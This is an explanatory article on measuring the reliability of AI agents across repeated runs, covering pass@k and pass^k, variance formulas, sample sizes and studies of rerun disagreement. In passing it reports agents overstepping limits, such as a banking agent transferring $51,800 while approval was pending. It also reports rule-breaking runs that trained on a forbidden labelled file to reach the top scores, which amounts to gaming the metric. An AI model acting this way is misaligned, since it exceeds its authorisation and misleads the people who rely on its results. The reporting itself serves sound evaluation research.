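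With few runs per problem, pass@k at large k can be very uncertain. Singh and Singh used published results from two Llama 3 models, with 10,000 runs on each of more than a hundred mathematics or programming problems. They calculated the range of possible values for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given only 16 runs per problem but unlimited problems of the same kind. In the best of four cases, the highest possible value was 1.5 times the lowest, and in the worst it was 2,612 times the lowest. The range can be this wide because a problem that a model rarely solves usually looks unsolvable in 16 runs. For example, a model solved one problem in 13 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, 16 runs would all fail 98% of the time, but 1,000 attempts would include at least one success 73% of the time.

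Researchers extrapolate anyway by assuming a shape for the distribution of p across tasks. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume a beta distribution, fit it to the success counts, and spend extra runs on the hardest tasks, which matter most at large k. Their forecasts came closer to the measured values than those of earlier methods, which fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the comparison by Singh and Singh, however, a beta forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85 on a set of school mathematics problems, although it erred far less in the other three cases. Such forecasts depend on the assumed shape, and Milletarì and Kundu point to a paper on the same limits, Pahan Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation Is an Assumption* (2026).

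### From one task to many

A company choosing an agent usually wants to know how well it does a kind of work, so it tests the agent on a sample of M tasks with N runs each. The average success rate over all the runs is a fair estimate of pass@1 for that kind of work. The estimate is uncertain both because the runs could have gone differently and because the sample could have contained different tasks.

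Milletarì and Kundu derive the combined variance. Suppose the tasks are independent draws from a large population in which p has mean μ and variance τ². Write pᵢ for the success probability of task i. If the pᵢ were known, the success rate on task i would have variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. Averaging M such rates divides the sum of their variances by M², so the runs contribute on average

E[p(1 − p)] / (NM).

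With perfect knowledge of every pᵢ, the average of the M values would still differ from μ, because another sample would contain easier or harder tasks. That contributes τ²/M. The law of total variance says that the two parts add:

Var = (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M.

More runs shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more tasks shrink everything.

Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks, each with a success probability p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and run each task 20 times. The average success rate is 48.3%, with a correct standard error of 7.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 34% to 63%. An analyst who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would get a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval of 43% to 53%. As the number of runs per task rises, this wrong standard error keeps falling towards zero, while the correct one levels off because there are still only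 20 tasks.

The same mistake occurs whenever results come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

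The normal approximation can also be unreliable again with only twenty tasks. Bowyer and colleagues simulated data with this grouped structure and found that neither ordinary standard errors nor the usual correction for groups gave reliable intervals on small sets. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at all sizes.

The τ² term belongs in the formula only when the conclusion is about tasks outside the test. A developer who wants to know only how an agent performs on these 20 tasks can drop it. The standard error is then 2.0 points, and more runs can make it arbitrarily small. A published error bar therefore needs a note on whether it applies only to the tested tasks or to the wider population of tasks.

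### More runs or more tasks?

The table uses the variance formula to compare different ways of dividing 400 runs. As before, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so τ² = 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] = 1/6.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average over the population | Typical standard error for one task's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points | 41 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points | 20 points |
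| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 100 | 14.6 points | 4 points |

(The 20-by-20 row gives 6.8 points instead of 7.3 because it uses the theoretical spread of p and not one simulated sample.)

Running each of 400 tasks once is best for estimating only the average success rate. But it gives almost no information about any single task, so anyone who needs to estimate pass^k or decide which tasks not to give an agent has to run each task more than once.

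Cost also pushes towards repetition, because a good task can be far more expensive than a run. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled with the help of law students and lawyers, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. If a new task costs as much as r runs, the variance of the average is smallest for a given budget at

N = √( r × E[p(1 − p)] / τ² ).

If p is evenly spread and each new task costs as much as 50 runs, the formula gives ten runs per task. If new tasks cost nothing, it gives zero, so one run per task, the minimum, is best. When the set of tasks is fixed, the first few repeats help most. In Miller's calculation for evenly spread p, two runs per task cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

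Both terms have to be estimated from data, and the obvious estimates are slightly biased. The product p̂(1 − p̂) is too small on average, so Zhou and colleagues multiply it by N/(N − 1), which corrects the bias exactly. The variance of the observed success rates overestimates τ² because it includes chance variation from the runs, which the analyst has to subtract.

Some evaluators lower the temperature so that they need fewer runs. Blackwell and colleagues recommend temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and found that three repeats of the whole test were then nearly always enough to predict the next score to within a percentage point. Miller advises against this unless the model will be used at that temperature, and gives the example of a model that answers true-or-false questions with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 each p becomes 0 or 1, which removes the variation between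 runs but triples the variance between tasks, τ², from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeats can't reduce that variance. The data of Blackwell and colleagues support Miller's caution. Their recommended settings raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on their larger test from 55% to 59%, so the repeats agreed more closely but no longer estimated the success rate at the original settings.

### Comparing two systems

An engineer who tries a new prompt, or suspects that a provider has changed the model, wants to know whether p is different. This takes many more runs than people tend to expect. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. On a single task, each version then needs about

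N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

runs, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the points on the bell curve that correspond to those two risks. Detecting a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 290 runs of each version. Even a collapse from 0.7 to 0.4 takes about 40.

Over many tasks, the comparison becomes more efficient if both systems attempt the same ones, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is

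M = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂) / δ².

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the two systems' average values of p(1 − p), N₁ and N₂ are their runs per task, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between their success probabilities. In Miller's main example, ω² is 1/9 and the variation between runs is zero. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points then takes 969 tasks, so Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Miller mistakenly derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' success probabilities. At that correlation ω² is 1/12 and about 727 tasks are enough, while 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third. Miller's advice still holds, because most tests also have variation between runs, which increases the number of tasks needed.

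Running each question several times can make up for having few questions. Miller calculates that, on a test of 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from about 13 percentage points to 7.5. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of real models and found that when two models answer the same questions, chance variation between runs usually adds more uncertainty to the comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a comparison with one run per problem can detect a difference of 11 points if it doesn't pair the two models' results problem by problem. Pairing them lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

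For published scores that come from one run per question, Wang also suggests treating the standard error of the difference between two models as roughly the standard error of one model's score. For a score of 70% on 500 questions, that is 2 points, so a lead of less than 4 points could easily be chance. The rule applies to correctness tests of the kind Wang studied and may not hold elsewhere.

Repeating a whole test a few times and looking at the spread of the final scores is a poor substitute for these calculations. The spread doesn't reflect the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, and a few scores give an unreliable estimate even of the run-to-run variation. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of that variation from the results on individual questions had about one five-hundredth of the variance of an estimate from the final scores.

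Ranking many models is harder still. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and if all of them were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still wrongly declare a winner in two or three pairs on average. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, therefore adjusts its results for the number of comparisons. Hariri and colleagues ran eleven models 80 times on each question of four mathematics competitions and measured how many runs the ranking needed to settle. Ranking by average accuracy took about 44 runs per question on one competition and 27 on another. Ranking by pass@k took about 70 and 49, and on the other two competitions it often failed to settle. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pass@k, because the reference ranking also used average accuracy, and pass@k may legitimately put models in a different order. But even average accuracy needed far more runs than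 most published tests use.

### The mix of tasks in use

All of these averages depend on which tasks are in the test. Software engineers describe a program's expected use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input the program will receive and the share of use each accounts for. If tasks of kind i make up a share wᵢ of use and the model solves them with probability pᵢ, the chance of success on the next task is Σ wᵢpᵢ.

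Suppose a model solves simple beams with probability 0.99 and beams over several supports with probability 0.7. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 84.5%. In an office where 80% of the beams are simple, the average is 93.2%. The tester can calculate both averages from the same test results if they are recorded separately for each kind of beam. Extra runs are most useful on kinds that are common and whose results vary a lot between runs.

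Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure reliability under a given profile as the probability of no failure over a stated number of future tasks. For ten tasks drawn independently in this office, that probability is 0.932¹⁰, or 49%. This calculation assumes the success probabilities are known. When they are estimated from a test, the uncertainty in the estimates also makes the reliability figure uncertain, and this uncertainty can be large. With a uniform prior, after 50 successes in 50 runs, the chance that the next 50 runs will all succeed is 51/101, or about 50%.

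## How much do outcomes change from run to run, and what does an average hide?

Two models can both average 60% on a test of 100 tasks but differ in how much their results vary between runs. One might have a 60% chance of solving each task on any run, while the other solves the same 60 tasks every time and never solves the other 40.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate (pass@1) | 60% | 60% |
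| All of three runs succeed (pass^3) | 21.6% | 60% |
| At least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) | 93.6% | 60% |
| Two runs of one task give different results | 48% | 0% |

A user can't tell from the average alone which kind of model this is, as with the two agents in the first section that both averaged 70%.

The last row gives the rerun disagreement, the chance that two runs of the same task differ in outcome. For a task with success probability p, it is 2p(1 − p), because either the first run succeeds and the second fails, or the reverse. It is 50% at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99, so most disagreements come from tasks with a middling p. Measuring how many such tasks a model has requires repeated runs.

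### Success in every run

In an early study, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now obsolete. They asked each model every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, 100 times and scored the same answers by three standards. The loosest counted a question as solved if most of the 100 answers were right, the next allowed about as many errors as a person makes, and the strictest allowed none. Scores fell steeply as the standard rose, and with no errors allowed, the models did about as well as random guessing.

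That comparison is unfair to the models, because a guesser would get a quarter of four-option questions right on a single run but almost none right 100 times in a row. Even a model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each run would fail the strictest standard on that question 63% of the time. The scores are now out of date, but the same answers could make a model look competent or useless depending on how often it had to be right.

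The study also compared a polite prompt ("please") with a commanding one ("I order you"). The wording changed the success rate on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, but which prompt did better varied by question, so the average over all questions hardly changed. An average hides this effect of wording just as it hides chance variation between runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The agent has to change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% with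 one harness at its recommended temperature. A developer who tests an agent once before a change and once after it could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement. They calculated that detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine full runs of each version, and detecting 1 point takes about 36.

The differences are much larger if every run has to succeed. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average with the R2E-Gym harness. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, so more than a third of the tasks would give mixed results in five runs. Devstral-2, a larger model, averaged 63.5% with a simpler harness, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. (The paper's introduction puts the largest gap between the best and worst case at 24.9 points, but that figure is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5.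 From pass^5 to pass@5, the gap for DeepSWE-preview is 37 points.)

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. With the simpler harness, it raised the standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's scores from 0.7 to 1.2 points and lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Two of the runs at temperature 0 show how a small difference can grow. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the task. The wider search is a plausible reason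 for the different outcomes, but one pair of runs can't prove it.

A solution can also pass all the hidden tests and still be flawed. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, wrote formal specifications for the same 500 tasks, which let software check a solution on every permitted input instead of a few examples. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions that passed all the hidden tests were flawed. If the same is true of other models, some of the tasks they appear to solve in every run have a faulty solution every time.

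### Steady totals and changing tasks

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 396 tasks that involve several online services, such as answering an email to move a family dinner and then texting the recipient. The test simulates 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. Each model ran three times on every task in each of five harnesses, for a total of 71,280 runs.

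The overall success rates of the three rounds were within one percentage point of each other. Yet two runs of the same model on the same task in the same harness had different outcomes in 21.7% of pairs. The average success rate was 49.2%, but all three runs succeeded in 32.9% of cases and at least one succeeded in 65.6%.

Both findings can be true because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks twice and the rerun disagreement is 22%. About 110 tasks change outcome, roughly 55 in each direction, and the totals typically differ by only about ten tasks, or 2 points. The average of p(1 − p) is half the rerun disagreement, so the earlier variance formula for a fixed set of tasks gives a single run's score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same median standard deviation on SWE-bench Verified. For 100 tasks with the same disagreement,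 the formula gives 3.3 points. Yang and colleagues saw larger swings in smaller groups of tasks. They divided the tasks into four types of about 100 each, and the best and worst of three scores were at least 5 points apart in 148 of the 240 combinations of model, harness and type.

A steady total is therefore mostly a sign that the test is large. Individual results are more informative for someone with one task. In the MultiVerse figures, a success raises the chance that the next run of that task succeeds from 49% to 78%, so more than one success in five would not repeat. After a failure, the next run succeeds 21% of the time.

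In the same data, switching from a plain harness to one of the four made for end users changed the outcome in 24.7% of pairs, only 3 points more than rerunning the task with nothing changed. A user who sees an agent fail once in one harness and succeed once in another has therefore probably seen ordinary run-to-run variation.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found an even sharper contrast on a small test for programming assistants. They wrote 16 scenarios, many of them from interviews in which programmers described their recent work. Each scenario has a version with a neutral simulated user and one with a mildly rude one, which makes 32 tasks. They ran the model GLM-5.1 on all of them five times. Its overall quality index, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 67.3 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. But automatic checks of the finished work gave these results:

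| Successful runs out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The model passed 72.5% of the checks on average. It passed all five times on 47% of the tasks and at least once on 97%. Results were therefore mixed on half of the tasks, although Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in a small set.

The index is steady partly because it averages six scores. Five come from a language model that judges qualities such as tool use and pleasantness, and the sixth is the pass rate. If one task changes from failure to success, the pass rate rises by 3.1 points, but this adds only half a point to the index. Even so, the pass rate accounted for 60.5% of the index's variance. A company that followed only the index would see it barely change when the assistant failed a task it had completed the day before.

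### Similar averages, different reliability

Real models with nearly the same average can also differ this way, though less than the two invented models do. In the MultiVerse results, GPT 5.4 averaged 53.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 51.4%, but the share of tasks solved in all three runs was slightly lower for GPT 5.4, at 33.9% against 34.8%.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences in a simulated cockpit. It tested twelve models on 73 emergencies, such as an engine failure or an electrical fire, based on the handbooks of two light aircraft. Each model attempted each emergency three times, without a handbook or checklist to consult. A run succeeded only if every required setting was right at the end and the model had broken no safety rule. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and emergency (30.6%), some runs succeeded and others failed.

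The models gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max had similar average success rates, 59.4% and 58.9%, but the Gemini model solved 31 of the 73 tasks in all three runs and the Qwen model solved 37. The difference is proportionally larger between deepseek-v4-pro and GLM-5.2, which averaged 46.1% and 45.7% but solved 21 and 15 tasks in all three runs. Both differences are six tasks and could be partly chance.

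In the cockpit study, Yuan and colleagues examined why runs failed. When a model left out a required step and failed, they checked whether either of its other two runs of the same task included that step. For ten of the twelve models, at least one did in more than half of these cases. They also read all 557 failed runs of four models. In 54% of these, the model had, for no visible reason, either left out a step that it carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency or undone a correct setting. Many of these failures were therefore not due to missing knowledge. A changing environment or inconsistent judging cannot explain them either, because the simulator is deterministic and decides success by fixed rules.

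With eight runs per task, Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gives a more detailed picture. The test has 50 tasks in two simulated banks, and four recent models attempted them. Half of the tasks involve a conversation with a simulated employee, who can supply information, approve payments and change instructions. These are the results on those 25 tasks:

| Model | Average success rate | Never solved | Solved in 1–7 of 8 runs | Solved in all 8 runs | pass^4 |
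|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 16 | 2 | 15.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 9 | 5 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 18 | 1 | 10.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 22 | 0 | 3.1% |

Opus and Sol have almost the same average, but Opus solved 18 of the 25 tasks at least once and Sol only 14, while Sol was nearly twice as likely to solve a task four times in a row. A bank that can run the model several times and check every result might prefer Opus, while one that acts on the first result would do better to find out which tasks Sol always solves. Grok is the closest of the four to the first invented model, since it solved 22 tasks at least once but none every time. With only 25 tasks, these profiles are rough, and Rupawalla treats the differences in average score between the models on this half of the test as inconclusive.

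In one task, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650 and had asked permission to send more. In one run, it read that the new request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway. In another, it waited for approval and then transferred the same amount. If the trial had included only the second run, the agent would have looked careful.

Other failures in Bank-World were much more consistent. In all 32 runs, the four models failed a task about a company's capacity to pay its suppliers. In another task, they charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 runs. Running such a task again will rarely help.

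Reliability also differs between models on visual programming tasks. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing software that they could run and see on screen. Of 29 tasks involving computer games, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 on the first run, and it solved 10 of those in all three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved three on the first run and only one of those in all three. A first success by Astra was therefore a good guide to whether it could solve the same task again, but Sol had too few successes for any firm conclusion.

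### One task, 52 runs

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeated one task many times, whereas these tests spread their runs over many tasks. The agent has to improve a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and it may try up to 40 versions. The researchers score the final version on a million flights that the agent has never seen. The score is the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original program scores 0.7148.

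One study combined three harnesses with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. All the runs that followed the rules improved the program, but by very different amounts. The pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing was 0.0107. For a team that runs an agent once, luck therefore matters at least as much as the choice between these pairings.

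Averaging three runs is often not enough to show which of two harnesses is better on the same model. The worse one still comes out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. Even the two most different harnesses on one model take about 66 runs each to tell apart. The effect of switching to a larger model in the same family was easier to detect. The switch raised the average score by 0.0091, and with about 150 runs of each model, the improvement was far beyond what chance could explain. Yet if each model were run only once, the smaller one would still score higher 28% of the time.

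The seven highest scores came from runs that broke the rules. The agent was allowed to measure its progress on a file of labelled flights but not to train the program on that file, and each prediction had to be independent of the other flights in the same batch. Ten of the 312 runs broke one of these rules. Excluding them lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. It also moves one pairing, which had five of the invalid runs, from third to fifth of six. A team that keeps only the highest score is therefore quite likely to pick a run that broke the rules.

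Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also calculated what happens if a team runs an agent three times, rejects any program that breaks the rules, and keeps the one that does best on the labelled file. The median final score rises from 0.7412 to 0.7493, which makes the improvement over the original program about 30% larger than with one run. The 5th percentile rises more, from 0.7220 to 0.7355. Three runs are therefore enough to get a better program, though far too few to compare agents reliably.

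This worked because the programs ranked almost the same on the labelled file as on the hidden test, and because the researchers inspected the code for violations. Many tasks have neither a good test nor an easy way to check for violations. The improvements were also partly specific to the year of the data, and the programs kept only a third of their gain on flights from the following year.

### Comparing the measurements

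Four studies report pass-or-fail results in enough detail to compare on a common scale. The table averages over all the systems in each study, and some entries are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Runs per task | Average success | Every run succeeds | Mixed results | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, online errands | 3 | 49% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Yuan and colleagues, cockpit | 3 | 39% | 23% | 31% | 20% |
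| Podivilov and colleagues, programming | 5 | 73% | 47% | 50% | 26% |
| Rupawalla, banking | 8 | 41% | 12% | 63% | 27% |

The share of tasks with mixed results is twice as high in the banking study as in the cockpit study. Most of that difference comes from the number of runs, since more runs give each task more chances to produce a different result. A task with p = 0.9 has mixed results in 27% of sets of three runs and in 57% of sets of eight. The rate at which two runs disagree does not grow with the number of runs, and it is much more similar across the studies, at 20% to 27%. It differs more between individual systems, and on the conversational banking tasks it was 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 41% for Grok 4.7.

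The studies grade runs differently, so finer comparisons between them are unreliable. In MultiVerse, language models do part of the grading. Human reviewers checked 200 runs and would have changed the final result of eight. If such errors occur at random and equally in both directions, they account for about 5 of the 21.7 points of disagreement. But similar disagreement in the cockpit study, where fixed rules determine the result, suggests that most of it is real. An error that a grader repeats on every run instead makes a task look more consistent than it is.

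A simulated user can also add variation. This effect seems small in MultiVerse, where two runs disagreed on 21.5% of the tasks that required a question to the user and on 22.0% of the simplest tasks, which had no such conversation. The harnesses also set different limits on each run. MultiVerse allowed up to 320 calls to the model, while the flight-delay study limited the number of experiments and the computing time.

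The choice of tasks probably matters most when applying these figures to everyday use. MultiVerse accepted a task only if a strong model had failed it and a correct solution existed. This excludes easy tasks, on which p is close to 1 and the outcome rarely changes, so people who mostly ask for easy things should see fewer changes than the table suggests. The programming scenarios in AgentLens are closer to daily work, and half of them still had mixed results, but Podivilov and colleagues deliberately chose a mid-range model that they expected to be inconsistent. Neither study measures rerun disagreement for the calculations in a particular engineering office, where a few common tasks may account for most of the work.

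## Do more capable models give more repeatable results?

Researchers disagree on whether more capable models give more repeatable results. Rabanser and colleagues compared models from a two-year period and concluded that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, found that switching to a stronger model removed most of the variation between runs. Both can be right, because results become less repeatable on tasks that earlier models almost always failed and more repeatable on tasks that they completed about half the time.

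### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on each task they used from two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, but they used only 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

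Their outcome-consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², the measure from the first section, with p estimated from the five runs. For a single task, it equals 1 minus twice the rerun disagreement:

| Success probability p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Two runs disagree | 0% | 18% | 50% | 42% | 18% | 0% |

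A model that always fails scores as highly as one that always succeeds, so improving a model can lower its score. A model that always gives the wrong answer of 30 kilonewton-metres for the beam scores 1, while a successor that gives the correct answer of 45 nine times out of ten scores 0.64.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to solve a task.

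The overall index is a poor predictor of whether a second run would succeed, because outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth of it. A third of the index is robustness, and another third is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The remaining third is consistency between runs, which covers outcomes, the steps an agent takes, and the time and money it uses. An agent that reaches the right answer by a different route each time therefore loses points. Robustness was between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, which left little room for improvement.

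Capable models look better on outcome consistency alone. The table shows scores from the Princeton research group's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, with the agents grouped by accuracy. The last column is calculated from these scores and allows for the small number of runs.

| Accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 | 8–12% |
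| 44–71% | 8 | 0.55–0.73 | 17–28% |
| 28% | 2 | 0.69–0.70 | 19% |
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 | 13% |

The four most accurate agents were also the four most consistent. The least accurate agent ranked fifth in consistency, mostly because it failed repeatedly. These figures combine the two tests, and Rabanser and colleagues report that the newest models did not reliably improve on both.

Two features of the study make its comparisons between models less certain. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but the reasoning models ran at their default settings. Random sampling could therefore add variation to the results of the six reasoning models, five of which date from 2025 or 2026. The comparison by size also mixes older and newer models. The small models include Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the 15, while GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 is classed as a frontier model.

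Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two tests, with one harness for each, and that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They note that running agents at temperature 0 may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### A corrected formula

Earlier versions of the study used a different formula for outcome consistency. Princeton's *Methodology* defined it as 1 minus the ratio of the runs' sample variance to p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate. Sample variance divides by K − 1 for K runs, so for pass-or-fail results it always equals K/(K − 1) times p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0.

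The old score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. A task with four successes scored 0, the same as a task with two. Under the corrected formula, they score 0.36 and 0.04. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The final version of the study also closed three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, so the project's older scores can't be compared with the new ones.

The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. At p = 0.5 the true value is 0, but the expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because a small number of runs often splits unevenly by chance. Rerun disagreement is a better measure for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

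### Is reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy, because two agents with equal accuracy can differ in how repeatable their results are. A model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tests.

The reply is right about present agents, but accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be well before it reaches 100%. For a given average accuracy a of at least 0.5, outcome consistency is lowest when every task has the same success probability, p = a, so it cannot fall below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so two agents can differ widely in consistency at 80% accuracy but very little at 99%. Even at 99%, a user may care a great deal about which tasks account for the 1% of runs that fail.

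### Two models on the same 90 failures

Bi and colleagues studied how well models find the cause of failures in software made up of many small services. The errors often appear in a service that is working properly. In one case, an online shop's inventory service stopped accepting connections but logged no errors. The shopping-cart service, which depended on it, logged hundreds, so a model that names the cart service as the cause is wrong.

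The test has 90 such cases from eight public datasets. A fixed rule counts a run as a success if the first component the model names is a true root cause. Bi and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times on every case in each of two harnesses. In one, the model queries the data with SQL. In the other, OpenAI's programming agent Codex, the model writes its own analysis code.

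They define a model's aptitude as the share of cases it solves in at least one of the three runs, and its unreliability as the share it solves in some runs but not all. Subtracting unreliability from aptitude gives the share solved in all three runs. The ranges below cover the two harnesses, and the last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
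| Average success rate | 69% | 84–87% |
| Solved at least once (aptitude) | 84–86% | 2–7 points higher |
| Solved only sometimes (unreliability) | 32–36% | 7–8% |
| Solved every time | about 50% | about 80% |
| Two runs disagree | 21–24% | 5% |

Most of Sol's advantage over Luna came from cases that Luna solved on some runs and missed on others. Sol could solve only a few cases that Luna never solved. Luna's rerun disagreement is typical of the studies in the previous section, while Sol's is about a quarter of that. Luna's three overall scores with Codex were 62%, 69% and 76%, so the score from a single run could easily have been misleading. Sol's scores were all between 86.7% and 87.8%.

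In the first of the three runs, Sol, the stronger model, queried fewer components than Luna in both harnesses, yet its success rate was 14 to 18 points higher. Both models queried the true root cause almost equally often, so Sol's main advantage was in drawing the right conclusion from the evidence. Giving either model more reasoning effort added only 2 to 4 points, and the runs took up to four times as long. Bi and colleagues ran the higher-effort settings only once, so their effect on repeatability is unknown.

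The drop in unreliable cases, from about 30 to six or seven, is too large to be chance. But it comes from one pair of OpenAI models on one kind of problem. The researchers had also removed cases whose data showed no evidence of the fault, so a good enough model could solve most of the rest.

### Tasks that a model half solves

Because rerun disagreement peaks at p = 0.5, the same improvement in a model can have opposite effects on two tests. Suppose every task in a hard test goes from p = 0.05 to p = 0.40, and every task in an easier test goes from 0.60 to 0.95:

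| | Success rate, old model | Success rate, new model | Disagreement, old model | Disagreement, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 5% | 40% | 9.5% | 48% |
| Easier test | 60% | 95% | 48% | 9.5% |
| Both combined | 32.5% | 67.5% | 28.75% | 28.75% |

Accuracy rises by 35 points on both tests. Variation between runs grows fivefold on the harder test and shrinks to a fifth on the easier one. On a test made up equally of both, accuracy more than doubles and variation between runs doesn't change.

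This would explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Luna already solved more than two-thirds of the cases on average, so moving to Sol mostly pushed tasks from middle values of p towards 1. The Princeton agents range from 17% to 80% accuracy and are least consistent in the middle of that range.

It may also explain why, on GAIA, consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easy level to the hard one, depending on the model. Rabanser and colleagues had expected results to vary most on questions of medium difficulty. A weak model may solve easy questions sometimes and hard ones never, so it becomes more consistent as the questions get harder. A strong model may always solve the easy ones but only sometimes solve the hard ones, so it becomes less consistent.

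*ORAgentBench* (2026) tests models on planning and optimisation problems, some of which are at the limit of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro can solve. The model attempted each task three times. It solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once and 7 all three times. It solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one all three times. One success on a hard task was therefore weak evidence that the model could solve it again.

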